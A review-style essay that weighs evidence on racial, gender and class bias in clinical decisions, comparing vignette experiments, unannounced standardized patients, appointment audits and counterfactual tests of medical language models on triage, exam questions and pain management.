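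Jessica Sheringham, that review's lead author, also led a 2017 experiment on lung cancer in England that varied patients' age, gender, ethnicity and class. General practitioners questioned simulated patients online and then decided whether to investigate for cancer. This let the researchers test whether unequal decisions arise because doctors ask some patients fewer questions, as the heart disease films suggest. The information doctors obtained influenced their decisions but did not explain the differences by ethnicity in who was investigated. The review rated the study good. The software failed to answer just under 5% of the doctors' inputs, and the researchers checked that these failures had not caused the results.

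### How often effects appear

FitzGerald and Hurst counted 25 vignette papers from 2003 to 2013 and reported that 20 found some kind of bias. However, eight of the papers appear to analyse the same filmed heart disease consultations. If those eight count as one experiment, 13 of 18 found bias.

The evidence on race is even more limited. Eight of the 25 papers varied only characteristics other than race, such as age, mental illness or whether patients seemed responsible for their own brain injury, and all eight found bias. The five papers that found no bias had all tested race. That leaves at most ten separate sets of data on race, and according to the review's own summaries, only three show that race affected decisions. In two of those three, race had an effect only in combination with class or the patient's behaviour.

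Meidert and colleagues, who covered 2011 to 2021, reported that 38 of 45 vignette studies found at least one difference in treatment decisions and 21 found none. These counts total 59, so at least 14 studies must be in both, presumably because they found a difference for one decision or group but not for another.

If a study counts as positive when it finds "at least one" difference, studies with more outcomes are more likely to count as positive by chance. If a cue has no effect and a researcher tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 24 outcomes, the number of questions in Haider's surgical vignettes, it is about 71%. Many experiments also test whether patient race interacts with class, age or the clinician's gender, and these extra tests make a false positive more likely.

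Small samples cause a related problem. A between-subject experiment needs about 200 clinicians for each version of the case to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in referrals from 90% to 80%. Many of these experiments had fewer than that in total. A small study reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so if journals prefer positive results, the published effects will be too big on average. The replications by Holzmeister and colleagues show how much this can matter. Small medical studies are open to the same problem, but the figure of 45% cannot simply be applied to them because the replications used online volunteers rather than clinicians.

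None of these reviews combined the results into an average effect. The experiments that report percentages suggest that race usually shifts an average clinician's decision by a few percentage points at most. Some found larger gaps in particular subgroups, but few researchers have tried to replicate those gaps. The direction of the effect is more consistent for gender in heart disease, where several analyses found that doctors did less for women, though many of those analyses share the same data. For race and pain, the direction varies from study to study.

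### Whether ambiguous decisions are more open to cues

Researchers often suggest that a patient's identity matters most when the clinical facts leave room for doubt, and hospital data give this some support. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Department Analgesic Prescription*, an analysis of US visits from 1997 to 1999, found that physicians treating migraine or back pain prescribed opioids less often to Black patients than to White patients. It found no significant difference by race for broken long bones, which show up on an X-ray.

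In *The interaction of patient race, provider bias, and clinical ambiguity*, Hirsh, Hollingshead and colleagues (2015) tested their prediction that doctors would be less likely to give opioids to Black patients, especially in ambiguous cases. They asked 129 residents and fellows to assess 12 computer-generated patients, each shown in a short video with a written case. In the clear cases, the patient had a fracture confirmed by X-ray and a pained expression. In the ambiguous cases, the patient reported severe back pain but had no objective findings and showed little pain in the face.

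Race had no overall effect. In the ambiguous cases, the doctors rated Black patients higher than White patients for both pain and opioid treatment, contrary to the prediction. In the clear cases, they rated White patients higher. The researchers acknowledged that, without an agreed standard of care, this pattern could mean that doctors paid too little attention to the facts of Black patients' cases or that they overtreated some White patients.

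Another, simpler possibility is that some of the difference comes from the particular patients in the study. Every doctor saw the same 12 patients, only three for each combination of race and ambiguity, and the researchers varied names and case details to make them realistic. The 1999 result may likewise have come partly from two actresses.

Hirsh and colleagues also tested whether race influenced individual doctors' decisions. Their numbers do not support their conclusion that doctors differed in this respect. At the threshold they used, the test would flag 10% of the doctors, or about 13 of 129, by chance alone for each decision. It flagged 12, 10, 13 and 12 for the four decisions they studied. The same test flagged 97 doctors whose pain ratings depended on how ambiguous the case was, so it could detect a strong influence when there was one.

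Other experiments give the ambiguity hypothesis mixed support. In a Portuguese study of 126 nurses, the patient's gender affected how the nurses explained pain when there was no diagnosis. But Tamayo-Sarver and colleagues found no effect of race even for migraine and back pain, the conditions with the widest gaps in the hospital data. In another US experiment, physicians were much more likely to suspect drug-seeking when patients with sciatica asked for a specific opioid, but their suspicion did not vary with the patient's race or gender. The trainees in Hoffman's experiment differed over a fracture and a kidney stone, even though both are fairly clear causes of severe pain.

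Reducing the doubt does not reliably remove an effect either. In a later version of the heart disease films, the researchers told half of the doctors to consider heart disease. Those doctors ordered more heart tests and prescriptions, but the differences by gender and age remained. Ambiguity may make some decisions more open to demographic cues, but these experiments do not show that it generally does. The effects vary with the decision, the way the case conveys identity and the clinician who responds, so results from one case do not reliably predict results in another.

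## How well vignette answers predict what clinicians do

A vignette experiment measures what clinicians choose on paper or on a screen. Researchers disagree about whether those choices show more or less bias than clinicians' treatment of real patients.

Vignettes may show less bias than practice does, partly because clinicians know someone is studying them. Sheringham and colleagues point out that few people will volunteer behaviour they recognise as biased. A doctor who guesses the study's purpose may therefore take care to treat the patients alike. Green and colleagues' 2007 experiment on clot-dissolving treatment gave different results among doctors who knew its aim. Doctors who dislike the subject can also decline to take part. Kugelmass (2016), in *Sorry, I'm Not Accepting New Patients*, notes that participation in laboratory studies of clinicians has been as low as 2%. Even a doctor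 who doesn't suspect the purpose has time to think about a written case. Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, suggest that this slower reasoning may hold back automatic reactions that would affect a consultation.

Vignettes may show a larger effect of identity than real visits would, because they contain so little information. If race is one of ten facts in a case, it is a tenth of what the doctor has to go on. In a clinic the doctor can also watch the patient move, ask further questions and do an examination, so race is a much smaller share of the information. But a real visit also adds cues, such as accent, clothes and manner, which could make the effect of identity larger. Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, so settling the question requires evidence from clinicians at work.

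### Quality scores on paper and in the clinic

Peabody and colleagues compared physicians' vignette answers with what the same physicians did in visits, though they measured quality of care rather than bias. In 1997, they sent standardized patients, who are actors trained to present the same case to each clinician, unannounced to 20 physicians at two US Veterans Affairs medical centres (*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, 2000). Each physician saw eight cases and also answered vignettes that matched them exactly. The researchers also read the medical records of the visits. They scored physicians on the percentage of recommended steps they carried out.

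Physicians scored 76.2% with the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% in the records. A repeat at four sites gave 73%, 68% and 63% (UCSF, 2004). So these physicians did not exaggerate their care on the vignettes, and they did more than they recorded. Studies of medical records therefore partly measure how thoroughly doctors take notes.

Studies in poorer countries, by contrast, suggest that vignettes overstate the quality of care. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, an article on rural clinics in low- and middle-income countries, cites growing evidence that doctors do less for real patients than they say they would in a hypothetical case. It concludes that vignettes measure knowledge well but practice much less well. *Measuring Knowledge of Community Health Workers at the Last Mile in Liberia* cites a study in which the rate of correct treatment for simple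 fever and diarrhoea was 9 percentage points higher in case scenarios than under direct observation. The gap was larger for severe illness.

Peabody's result, which researchers often cite in defence of vignettes, does not show that vignettes detect bias. Suppose that in practice physicians carry out 80% of the recommended steps for White patients and 72% for Black patients, an average of 76%. If they scored 71% on vignettes for both groups, the averages would agree about as well as Peabody's did, but the vignettes would show no racial gap. To validate a vignette as a test of bias, researchers have to compare the gap between patient groups in vignette scores with the gap in practice.

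### Unannounced patients of different races

In *The Influence of Patient Race and Activation on Pain Management*, Shields, Griggs and colleagues (2019) measured a racial gap in real clinics. They trained Black and White actors to play a 62-year-old man with advanced lung cancer whose opioid tablets no longer controlled his bone pain. The researchers mailed each clinic a realistic medical record, and the actor then came to the appointment with a hidden recorder. The 96 physicians, a mix of oncologists and primary care doctors in New York, Indiana and Michigan, had agreed to two such visits without knowing when they would happen. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see either two Black actors or two White ones. One of the two actors asked more questions and made more requests than the other.

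Physicians prescribed an opioid in 78% of visits by White actors and 70% of visits by Black actors, according to figures Fiscella and colleagues later published from the same experiment. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.44), so the difference was not statistically significant. Black actors had higher odds of receiving a dose that met the guidelines (odds ratio 1.78, interval 0.88 to 3.59), but that difference was not significant either. Most visits in both groups ended without an adequate dose, which physicians prescribed in only 38% of visits overall.

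The data are consistent with no racial gap in prescribing, but also with a gap as large as the one in the 1999 chest pain experiment, so it is easy to read too much into the abstract's conclusion that race "was not associated" with prescribing. With about 90 visits for each race, the raw gap was 8 points, with a confidence interval from roughly 21 points lower for Black patients to 5 points higher. The interval would be slightly wider if it accounted for each physician being visited twice.

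Shields and colleagues did find a difference among oncologists, who were less likely to prescribe opioids to Black actors (odds ratio 0.24, interval 0.07 to 0.81), but not among primary care doctors. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication. They also suggested that race may matter little here because doctors broadly agree on giving opioids for advanced cancer. But physicians prescribed no opioid in more than a quarter of the visits, which suggests they still had some discretion.

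Using unannounced actors reduces suspicion but does not remove it. When asked afterwards, physicians identified the actor in 15% of visits, and excluding those visits did not change the results. The consent form is a greater concern. Fiscella and colleagues describe the physicians as blind to the study's aims, but the form told them that the study examined communication with patients according to characteristics such as "behavior, ethnicity, race, sex, literacy, socioeconomic status, and education". Up to 18 months passed between consent and the last visit, so many physicians may have forgotten what the form said.

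### Requests for a first appointment

In an audit study, the researcher contacts providers as an ordinary patient would and counts the replies, without asking for consent or revealing that a study is under way. Kugelmass did this with 320 psychotherapists in New York City, all in solo practice and in the same health insurer's network. Actors recorded voicemail messages describing symptoms of depression or anxiety, naming that insurer and asking for a weekday evening appointment. Names and speech patterns conveyed race, and vocabulary and grammar conveyed class. Each therapist received two messages a month apart, one from a Black caller and one from a White caller of the same class and gender.

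| Caller | Calls | Appointment offers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, middle-class | 160 | 45 | 28% |
| Black, middle-class | 160 | 27 | 17% |
| White, working-class | 160 | 13 | 8% |
| Black, working-class | 160 | 12 | 8% |

The class gap is about 15 percentage points. The racial gap is 11 points among middle-class callers and almost zero among working-class callers. Only one of the 80 therapists called by the Black working-class man offered him the weekday evening appointment that callers had asked for, while 20% of those called by the White middle-class woman offered her one.

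These are large effects on real behaviour, but the method has two weaknesses. About 31% of the therapists' return messages neither offered nor refused an appointment ("Please call me back", for example). Kugelmass counted these as no offer, though some of those therapists might have offered one in the next call. Also, a single actor voiced all the callers of each race and gender, so the racial comparison rests on two Black and two White voices, a weakness it shares with the 1999 experiment. The class comparison is more reliable because the same actors played both classes.

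The audit also bears on the complaint that vignettes give clinicians too little information. A therapist who listens to a voicemail has only a name, a voice and a few sentences, so the experiment is realistic even though it provides as little information as a vignette. Identity may weigh heavily at this stage because the therapist knows little else, as critics argue about vignettes. That is a reason not to apply the result to decisions in the consulting room, where the clinician knows much more.

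Psychotherapy may also be an unusual case. *Gender Identity, Race, and Ethnicity-based Discrimination in Access to Mental Health Care* (Fumarco, Harrell and colleagues, 2020) notes that mental health providers have more discretion than others over which patients they accept. Kugelmass chose therapists who had no office staff, so no colleague saw their decisions. But an earlier Canadian audit that Kugelmass cites found a class gap among office staff too. They were less likely to offer lower-class callers a primary care appointment, even though public insurance covered everyone.

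### A language model trained on triage decisions

Standardized patients are expensive, and audits only cover getting an appointment. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, tried to avoid both limits by using a language model to study nurses' past decisions. They used records from the adult emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital, where a triage nurse gives each arriving patient a score from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). They excluded some visits, such as those for conditions that only one sex can have, which left 144,888.

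The researchers first trained a model on half of the visits to predict the nurse's score from the notes, vital signs and other recorded details, including the patient's sex. They then used a second model to rewrite the records in the other half, swapping the patient's sex without changing the clinical content. Finally, the first model scored both versions of each record. The method assumes that a model that has learned to imitate the nurses has also learned their biases.

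The score changed in 8.4% of the counterfactual pairs, but most of these changes cancelled out. Changing the patient from male to female made 4.9% of scores less urgent and 3.6% more urgent, a net shift of 1.3 percentage points towards less urgent scores. Changing the patient from female to male made 4.6% more urgent and 3.8% less urgent, a net shift of 0.8 points towards more urgent scores. Overall, the same record was about 1.1 points more likely to receive a less urgent score when the patient was female (95% interval 0.89 to 1.29).

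An earlier version of the analysis gave 2.1%, and *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) still quotes that figure. It matches the sum of the two net shifts, 1.3 and 0.8. Each record changes sex in only one direction, so the shifts should be averaged rather than added. The correction also lowers the team's projection of less urgent scores for women in France from more than 200,000 a year to about 110,000. The researchers now say even the lower number should carry little practical weight.

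It is harder to tell whether the 1.1-point difference comes from the nurses or from the model. In one check, the researchers removed the field that records the patient's sex and changed the sex only in the wording of the notes. Scores shifted towards greater urgency both when men became women (by a net 10.3 points) and when women became men (by 12.3). The patient's sex cannot explain an increase in both cases, so the rewriting itself must have affected the scores. This effect is about ten times as large as the bias the study reports. It mostly disappears in the full comparison, where the sex field changes too, but it shows how sensitive the model is to edits that should not matter.

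Information that nurses don't record could also explain the result. Suppose men who come to the hospital look sicker on average, in ways that the nurse sees but does not write down. The model would learn that "male" predicts a more urgent score, and changing the word would change the score even if no nurse had treated men and women differently. The researchers argue that real differences in how ill men and women are cannot produce their result, because each pair describes the same patient. But the model learned what sex predicts by comparing different patients, so those differences can still affect its scores. Statistical adjustment of medical records has the same weakness.

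Guerra-Adames and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the effect comes from the nurses. It appeared in visits triaged by female nurses and was close to zero for male nurses, a difference that random noise in the model would not produce. An earlier paper by the same team, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (2025), also found a stronger effect with female nurses and a weaker one with experienced nurses. However, unrecorded differences between the nurses' patients could produce the same pattern. The researchers say their findings are not direct proof of how clinicians behave at the bedside. Their method was meant to go beyond vignettes, but the test they propose to confirm it is a vignette experiment, in which clinicians would triage original and altered notes without knowing which is which.

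### Whether implicit bias scores predict decisions

Many researchers attribute unequal treatment to implicit bias, the area where vignette results and practice differ most. In a 2017 review, FitzGerald and Hurst found evidence of implicit bias in 35 of 42 papers and reported that every study that looked for a link between bias and lower quality of care found one. Another 2017 review, by Dehon and colleagues, looked only at racial bias and clinical decisions. Fiscella and colleagues report that just two of the nine studies in that review found a significant relationship.

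The two reviews mostly counted different things. Twenty of FitzGerald and Hurst's 35 positive papers were vignette experiments that never measured implicit bias. In what the reviewers call "the assumption method," researchers who find that clinicians treat two patients differently assume that the clinicians meant to be fair and that part of the difference must be unconscious. A vignette cannot test that assumption. The links with quality of care also involved outcomes other than treatment and biases other than racial ones. In one study of 44 nurses, prejudice against people who inject drugs helped to explain why stressed nurses wanted to change jobs. The review excluded students and its search ended in March 2013, so it could not include Haider's null results for medical students and surgical clinicians.

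For race, Dehon's nine studies are therefore the better guide to whether scores predict clinical decisions, and they mostly suggest that scores do not, at least in vignettes. Studies of real consultations have more often found a relationship. In those studies, doctors with higher scores got lower ratings from patients for their care, had shorter visits or did more of the talking. Either the vignettes miss a real effect, or the observational studies pick up other differences between the doctors and their patients.

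Fiscella and colleagues could separate these explanations because the lung cancer experiment had assigned actors at random. They gave the physicians a reaction-time test with Black and White faces and found that the racial gap in prescribing grew with the score. For each additional point on the test, the odds of an opioid prescription multiplied by about 4.8 for White actors and by about 0.5 for Black actors. The Black-to-White ratio of these multipliers, 0.11, was statistically significant (P = 0.029), although neither trend was significant alone. A point is a large difference, about twice the standard deviation of the scores.

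The trends cross, with physicians who had high bias scores favouring White patients and those with low scores favouring Black patients. If that is right, it explains how race could change many individual decisions and leave only a small average gap. The White trainees in Hoffman's experiment showed a similar pattern with false beliefs. A relationship with bias scores, in this experiment or in Green's, is therefore evidence only that the gap differs from one doctor to another, not that Black patients receive worse care overall. Since guidelines support stronger pain relief for this patient, the physicians with low scores who withheld it from White actors were also making an error.

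But the finding is fragile. The researchers tested seven outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Prescribing and how fully the physician explored the patient's pain showed the relationship. How much the physician dominated the conversation did not, contrary to the observational studies. When the researchers split the test into faces with and without an expression of pain, neither half gave a significant result. Physicians also took the test after the visits, and those who had seen Black actors scored higher on average (1.02 against 0.79). The difference may be due to chance, but testing physicians beforehand would have ruled out any effect of the visits on their scores. The printed confidence interval, 0.064 to 0.783, probably contains a misprint, since its lower limit does not fit the estimate and 0.016 would.

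### What each design can establish

| Design | Isolates the effect of the cue | Observes real behaviour | Can follow patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette experiment | Yes | No | No |
| Unannounced standardized patients | Yes, apart from differences between actors | Yes, among clinicians who consent | No |
| Appointment audit | Yes, apart from differences between voices | Yes, but only access to care | No |
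| Model trained on past decisions | In the model, not in the clinicians | Indirectly, through records | Only if linked to later records |
| Analysis of patient records | No | Yes, as far as staff record it | Yes |

No design fills all three columns, so linking a clinician's reaction to a patient's later health takes more than one kind of study.

The study designs agree most on the direction of differences between groups. Women fared slightly worse in the Bordeaux analysis and in most of the filmed heart disease consultations. Working-class callers fared worse in the audits, and doctors in the emergency medicine vignettes prescribed slightly more opioids to patients described with socially desirable details. Neither the lung cancer experiment nor the larger vignette experiments found a clear average difference in pain treatment by race, though the lung cancer experiment was too small to provide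 much evidence.

Kugelmass's audit found gaps of 11 and 15 points, while vignettes usually find gaps of a few points. The decisions are too different to conclude that vignettes understate bias by that much. Therapists have no guideline for whose calls to return, whereas a doctor seeing a patient in pain has a standard of care to follow. But the audits do show that vignettes can miss unequal treatment, because vignettes start with the patient already in the room. This may partly explain why hospital and insurance records show wider racial gaps than experiments on clinicians do.

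It is still unclear whether vignettes understate or overstate the bias clinicians show when making the same decision in the clinic. Peabody's design could answer this if both the actors and the matching vignettes varied the patient's race. Researchers could then compare the racial gap in the same doctors' vignette answers and clinic visits. The study would need many more than 20 physicians. To detect a fall in prescribing from 78% to 70% with 80% power, researchers would need about 470 visits for each race, five times as many as in the lung cancer experiment.

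## Experiments that tell a medical model who the patient is

Many experiments on clinicians were too small to rule out a gap large enough to matter. With language models, researchers can collect a large sample in a few days for a few dollars, but their results still conflict. Some report bias in every model they tested, while others find no difference between patients that remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Most of these experiments state the patient's demographics explicitly.

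### Stereotypes and changed recommendations

In an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, Zack and colleagues asked the model to write cases of particular diseases. The patients it invented fitted stereotypes and did not match the real mix of people who have those diseases. Two newer models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, did worse on the same exercise, according to Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*. Both overrepresented Black patients in conditions such as lupus and high blood pressure. Median misrepresentation was 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for GPT-4.

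A model that writes stereotyped cases, for example by making too many of its fictional lupus patients Black, may still give the same advice to a Black patient and a White patient with the same symptoms.

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested models' recommendations directly. They used a language model to write 500 emergency cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Each case appeared once without a demographic label and 23 times with one, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". Nine other models answered four multiple-choice questions about each version: whether the case was urgent, how much testing the patient needed, whether to admit them, and whether they needed a mental health assessment.

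The team doubled the number of cases to 1,000 for the final version, published in 2025, and used 32 labelled versions of each, producing more than 1.7 million outputs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the main results. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ (sexual and gender minorities). They recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

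The 2024 version gives more detail on effect sizes, which depended heavily on the question. Across all the models, being Black, Native American, unhoused or transgender raised the chance of an "urgent" answer by less than two percentage points. One model's testing score was 7.4% higher for high-income patients than for those without a label. GPT-4o's score for recommending a mental health assessment was 73.3% higher for unhoused patients. Omar and colleagues calculated bias as a difference between average scores, so the last two figures are probably percentage points.

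In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later put the same four questions to GPT-5, using 500 cases and 32 labels. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended a mental health assessment in every case, whereas GPT-4o did so in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups.

That result is clearly an error, even without a reference answer for each case. Five hundred different emergency patients cannot all need a mental health assessment, so GPT-5 must have been responding to the label rather than the symptoms. The higher urgency assigned to Black patients in the earlier tests is harder to judge without reference answers.

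### Changed answers and wrong answers

Exam questions can show whether a changed answer is also a wrong one, because each question has a single correct answer.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, selected 801 questions from a question bank for the US medical licensing exam, leaving out any where race, sex or income could affect the correct answer. They produced six versions of each, describing the patient as White, Black, male, female, high-income or low-income, for a total of 4,806. The five models they tested answered more accurately when the patient belonged to the more privileged group. The gap was about 10 points for GPT-4.1, the least biased model, and more than 28 points for the most biased. Xiao and colleagues later renamed the test FairMedQA and used it on twelve models, finding gaps of 3 to 19 points.

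These losses of accuracy are real, but the researchers designed the text to cause them. One model wrote a description of the patient's background meant to provoke bias, and a second worked it into the case. A third, GPT-4o-mini, checked whether the new version triggered bias. If it did not, the system could revise it up to twice. Human reviewers checked that the clinical facts stayed the same.

An older benchmark made simpler changes, such as replacing "male" with "female", and produced much smaller gaps in the same two models:

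| Comparison | Model | Gap with simple changes | Gap with provocative descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female | GPT-4-turbo | 0.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Male and female | GPT-4o | 1.5 points | 14.1 points |
| White and Black | GPT-4-turbo | 1.1 points | 20.1 points |
| White and Black | GPT-4o | 4.2 points | 18.7 points |

Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the added descriptions, not from the words naming the patient's race or sex. The two descriptions in each pair also differ in more than the patient's identity. FairMedQA is good evidence that irrelevant details about a patient's life can mislead a model, but it does not measure how often a Black patient would get a worse answer in ordinary use.

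*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) also used licensing exam questions. Six models answered 150 questions, first as written and then with each of six different openings, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The answer differed from the original in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. The study did not check whether the changed answers were right.

This is weak evidence of bias, for several reasons. Some openings contradicted the case, such as one that introduced a 45-year-old White man before the question described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. The study also ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary between runs, and did not report the instability floor. Finally, a model that is often guessing will change its answers after almost any edit. The least accurate model, OpenBioLLM, answered 55.0% of the questions correctly and changed 59.3%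 of its answers, while the most accurate, MedGemma, answered 87.1% correctly and changed 16.0%.

The overall rate of 20.3% also doesn't match the six models' published rates of change, which average 36%. Each model contributed the same number of comparisons, so the two figures should be equal.

### Gender and triage scores

Young and Matthews built the EQUITRIAGE test from the records of a Boston emergency department. They made 9,346 counterfactual pairs by changing the patient's gender and adding a matching first name. Five models scored each version on the Emergency Severity Index, a triage scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). In a separate condition, the researchers removed the patient's name, age and gender from both versions. The two middle columns of the table were calculated from the published flip rates and ratio between the two directions of flip.

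| Model | Flip rate | Woman scored less urgent | Man scored less urgent | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

Before the test, the researchers decided to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation. All five models exceeded that threshold, so they concluded that all five were sensitive to gender. The last column casts doubt on this for three of them. Without the name, age and gender, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining flips must come from the model's own instability. DeepSeek and Mistral flipped about as often without these details as with them, and Nemotron flipped more often without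 them. Gemini almost stopped flipping, so most of its earlier flips were responses to the patient's identity.

When DeepSeek scored the two versions of a case differently, it gave the woman the less urgent score more than twice as often as the man. This imbalance disappeared when the researchers removed the identifying details. DeepSeek would probably have changed about as many answers anyway, but the patient's gender affected which version got the less urgent score. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where the woman's score was less urgent in 91 pairs and the man's in 10.

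DeepSeek's net shift against women was 4.4 percentage points, and Gemini's was 1.7. The model that Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained on nurses' decisions in Bordeaux had a net shift of 1.1 points. Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but its net shift slightly favoured women, so the flip rate alone is a poor guide to which model treats women worse.

The only reference answer in these data is the score a nurse gave the real patient, and nurses may be biased too. Gemini's errors are clearest among patients the nurse scored as most urgent, because any less urgent score is under-triage if the nurse was right. In that group, Gemini gave the less urgent score to the woman in 75 pairs and to the man in 37.

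Telling the models to ignore demographics did not reliably help. Gemini's flip rate stayed at 11.7%, although its bias against women shrank. GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%.

### The effect of adding any detail at all

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 352 children's emergency visits. They recorded each model's score for the case alone, then added a line of context, such as the child's race, insurance or housing, and counted how often the score changed. They instructed the models to ignore such details.

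The small model Qwen2.5-7B changed its score in 19.0% of cases when the added line described the child as Black, and in 15.9% when it described the child as White. Random variation cannot explain these changes, because the model gave identical answers in five repeated runs. Most of them must come from adding a line about race, rather than from which race it named.

A better way to isolate the effect of identity is to compare two added lines with each other. The published percentages for Qwen2.5-7B convert into these numbers of cases, out of 352:

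| Line added to the case | Score became less urgent | Score became more urgent | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 31 | 25 | 6 less urgent |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 37 | 30 | 7 less urgent |
| Stable housing | 64 | 2 | 62 less urgent |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 9 | 55 | 46 more urgent |

The net difference between a Black child and a White child is one case in 352. Housing has a very large effect that can't be seen in the overall rate of change, because the two housing lines changed almost the same number of scores (66 and 64) but in opposite directions.

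Larger models were not more stable. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, changed its score more than half the time when the researchers added a line about race or language. Further training on triage cases helped much more, reducing how often Qwen2.5-7B changed its score across all types of added line from 16.0% to 5.3%. The retrained model still raised the urgency in every case when the added line said that the child was having a seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore added text.

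### A large null result for pain

In November 2026, Young and Matthews looked for racial bias in language models' advice on pain and did not find that the models recommended less medication for Black patients than for White patients (*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, 2026). A model trained on human writing might learn this bias because doctors in the United States have long given Black patients less pain medication than White patients.

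Their design avoids several of the problems in the earlier studies. Each case appeared with eight patients, a man and a woman from each of four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). The researchers compared the other seven patients with the White man instead of with a patient of no stated identity, so every version contained the same kind of information. Where possible, they gave both versions in a comparison the same random seed, a number that controls the model's random choices. They also measured the instability floor.

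The researchers began with four small models and six cases of acute pain. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. A test like that would find no bias because the model never assesses the patient. The researchers therefore replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing or guarding an injured leg.

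With this change, no difference between patients remained significant after correction. The models changed their opioid decisions about as often when the researchers reran the identical case as when they changed the patient. But six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the results could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations.

The second, much larger study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model at one setting, such as with extended reasoning on or off. The models answered the same six cases, and most also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public dataset written by a clinician. The researchers collected 58,080 responses for about $15 in fees. Of 1,386 comparisons between the White man and another patient, 25 had a P value below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for the full set of comparisons.

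That count makes the result sound stronger than it is. Almost half of the comparisons (672) used only the six original cases. With six cases, the P value can't fall below 0.031 even if the difference is perfectly consistent, so those comparisons had no realistic chance of remaining significant after correction. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the 714 comparisons based on Q-Pain.

The equivalence tests are more informative because they show how large a difference the data can exclude. Young and Matthews set the margin for pain ratings at one point on a scale from 0 to 10, half the change that is clinically meaningful for patients with chronic pain. All 574 differences in pain ratings were within that margin. In the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point. For practical purposes, these models gave the same pain rating whatever the patient's stated race or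 sex.

The evidence on opioids is weaker:

| Q-Pain decision | Differences tested | Shown to be within 10 points | Shown to be within 5 points | Margin that covers every difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer an opioid | 238 | 229 | 170 | 16.3 points |
| Choose the high dose | 238 | 222 | 118 | 15.7 points |

The larger vignette experiments on clinicians found racial gaps of a few points at most, and many of these comparisons could have missed a gap of that size. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they had little room to offer one to other patients more often. The correct answer in all 50 cases was a low dose of an opioid, so the test cannot show whether a model would give some patients opioids that they should not have.

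Six differences remained significant after a less strict correction, which accounted only for the seven patients compared within each configuration. All six favoured Black patients, with higher pain ratings or more opioid offers. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men. The differences in pain ratings were no larger than 0.17 points. All six differences appeared when the case stated the patient's race. Young and Matthews suggest that developers may have trained models to take particular care when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this.

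### The patient called Greg Baker

The researchers also ran both studies using names instead of stating the patient's race, because a model might respond cautiously to the word "Black" but not to a name such as Jamal Washington. They predicted that models would rate pain lower and recommend fewer strong opioids for patients with Black and Hispanic names. No model did so in the first study, and no name comparison in the second was statistically significant after either correction.

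One model in the first study, Google's Gemma 3, rated White men's pain slightly lower than that of all seven other groups. The study used two names for each group, and the difference came almost entirely from one White man, Greg Baker, whose average rating of 7.67 was the lowest of all 16 names. The other White man, Todd Walsh, averaged 7.77, close to everyone else.

The other groups' pain ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used Greg Baker alone, they might have concluded that Gemma rates White men's pain lower than everyone else's. The difference between the two names is small, and the researchers did not test it formally, so it may be due to chance. The 1999 chest pain experiment had a similar weakness because it used only two Black actresses.

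### Why the studies disagree

The studies agree more about race than their conclusions suggest. When the clinical facts were the same and the cue was a simple label, race had little effect on average. It changed urgency by less than two points in the 2024 version of Omar's study and by one case in 352 for Qwen2.5-7B, and it changed pain ratings by a fraction of a point. FairMedQA is the main exception, and its cases contain descriptions designed to provoke bias. The largest effects of simple labels involve housing, sexual orientation and gender identity, none of which the pain study tested.

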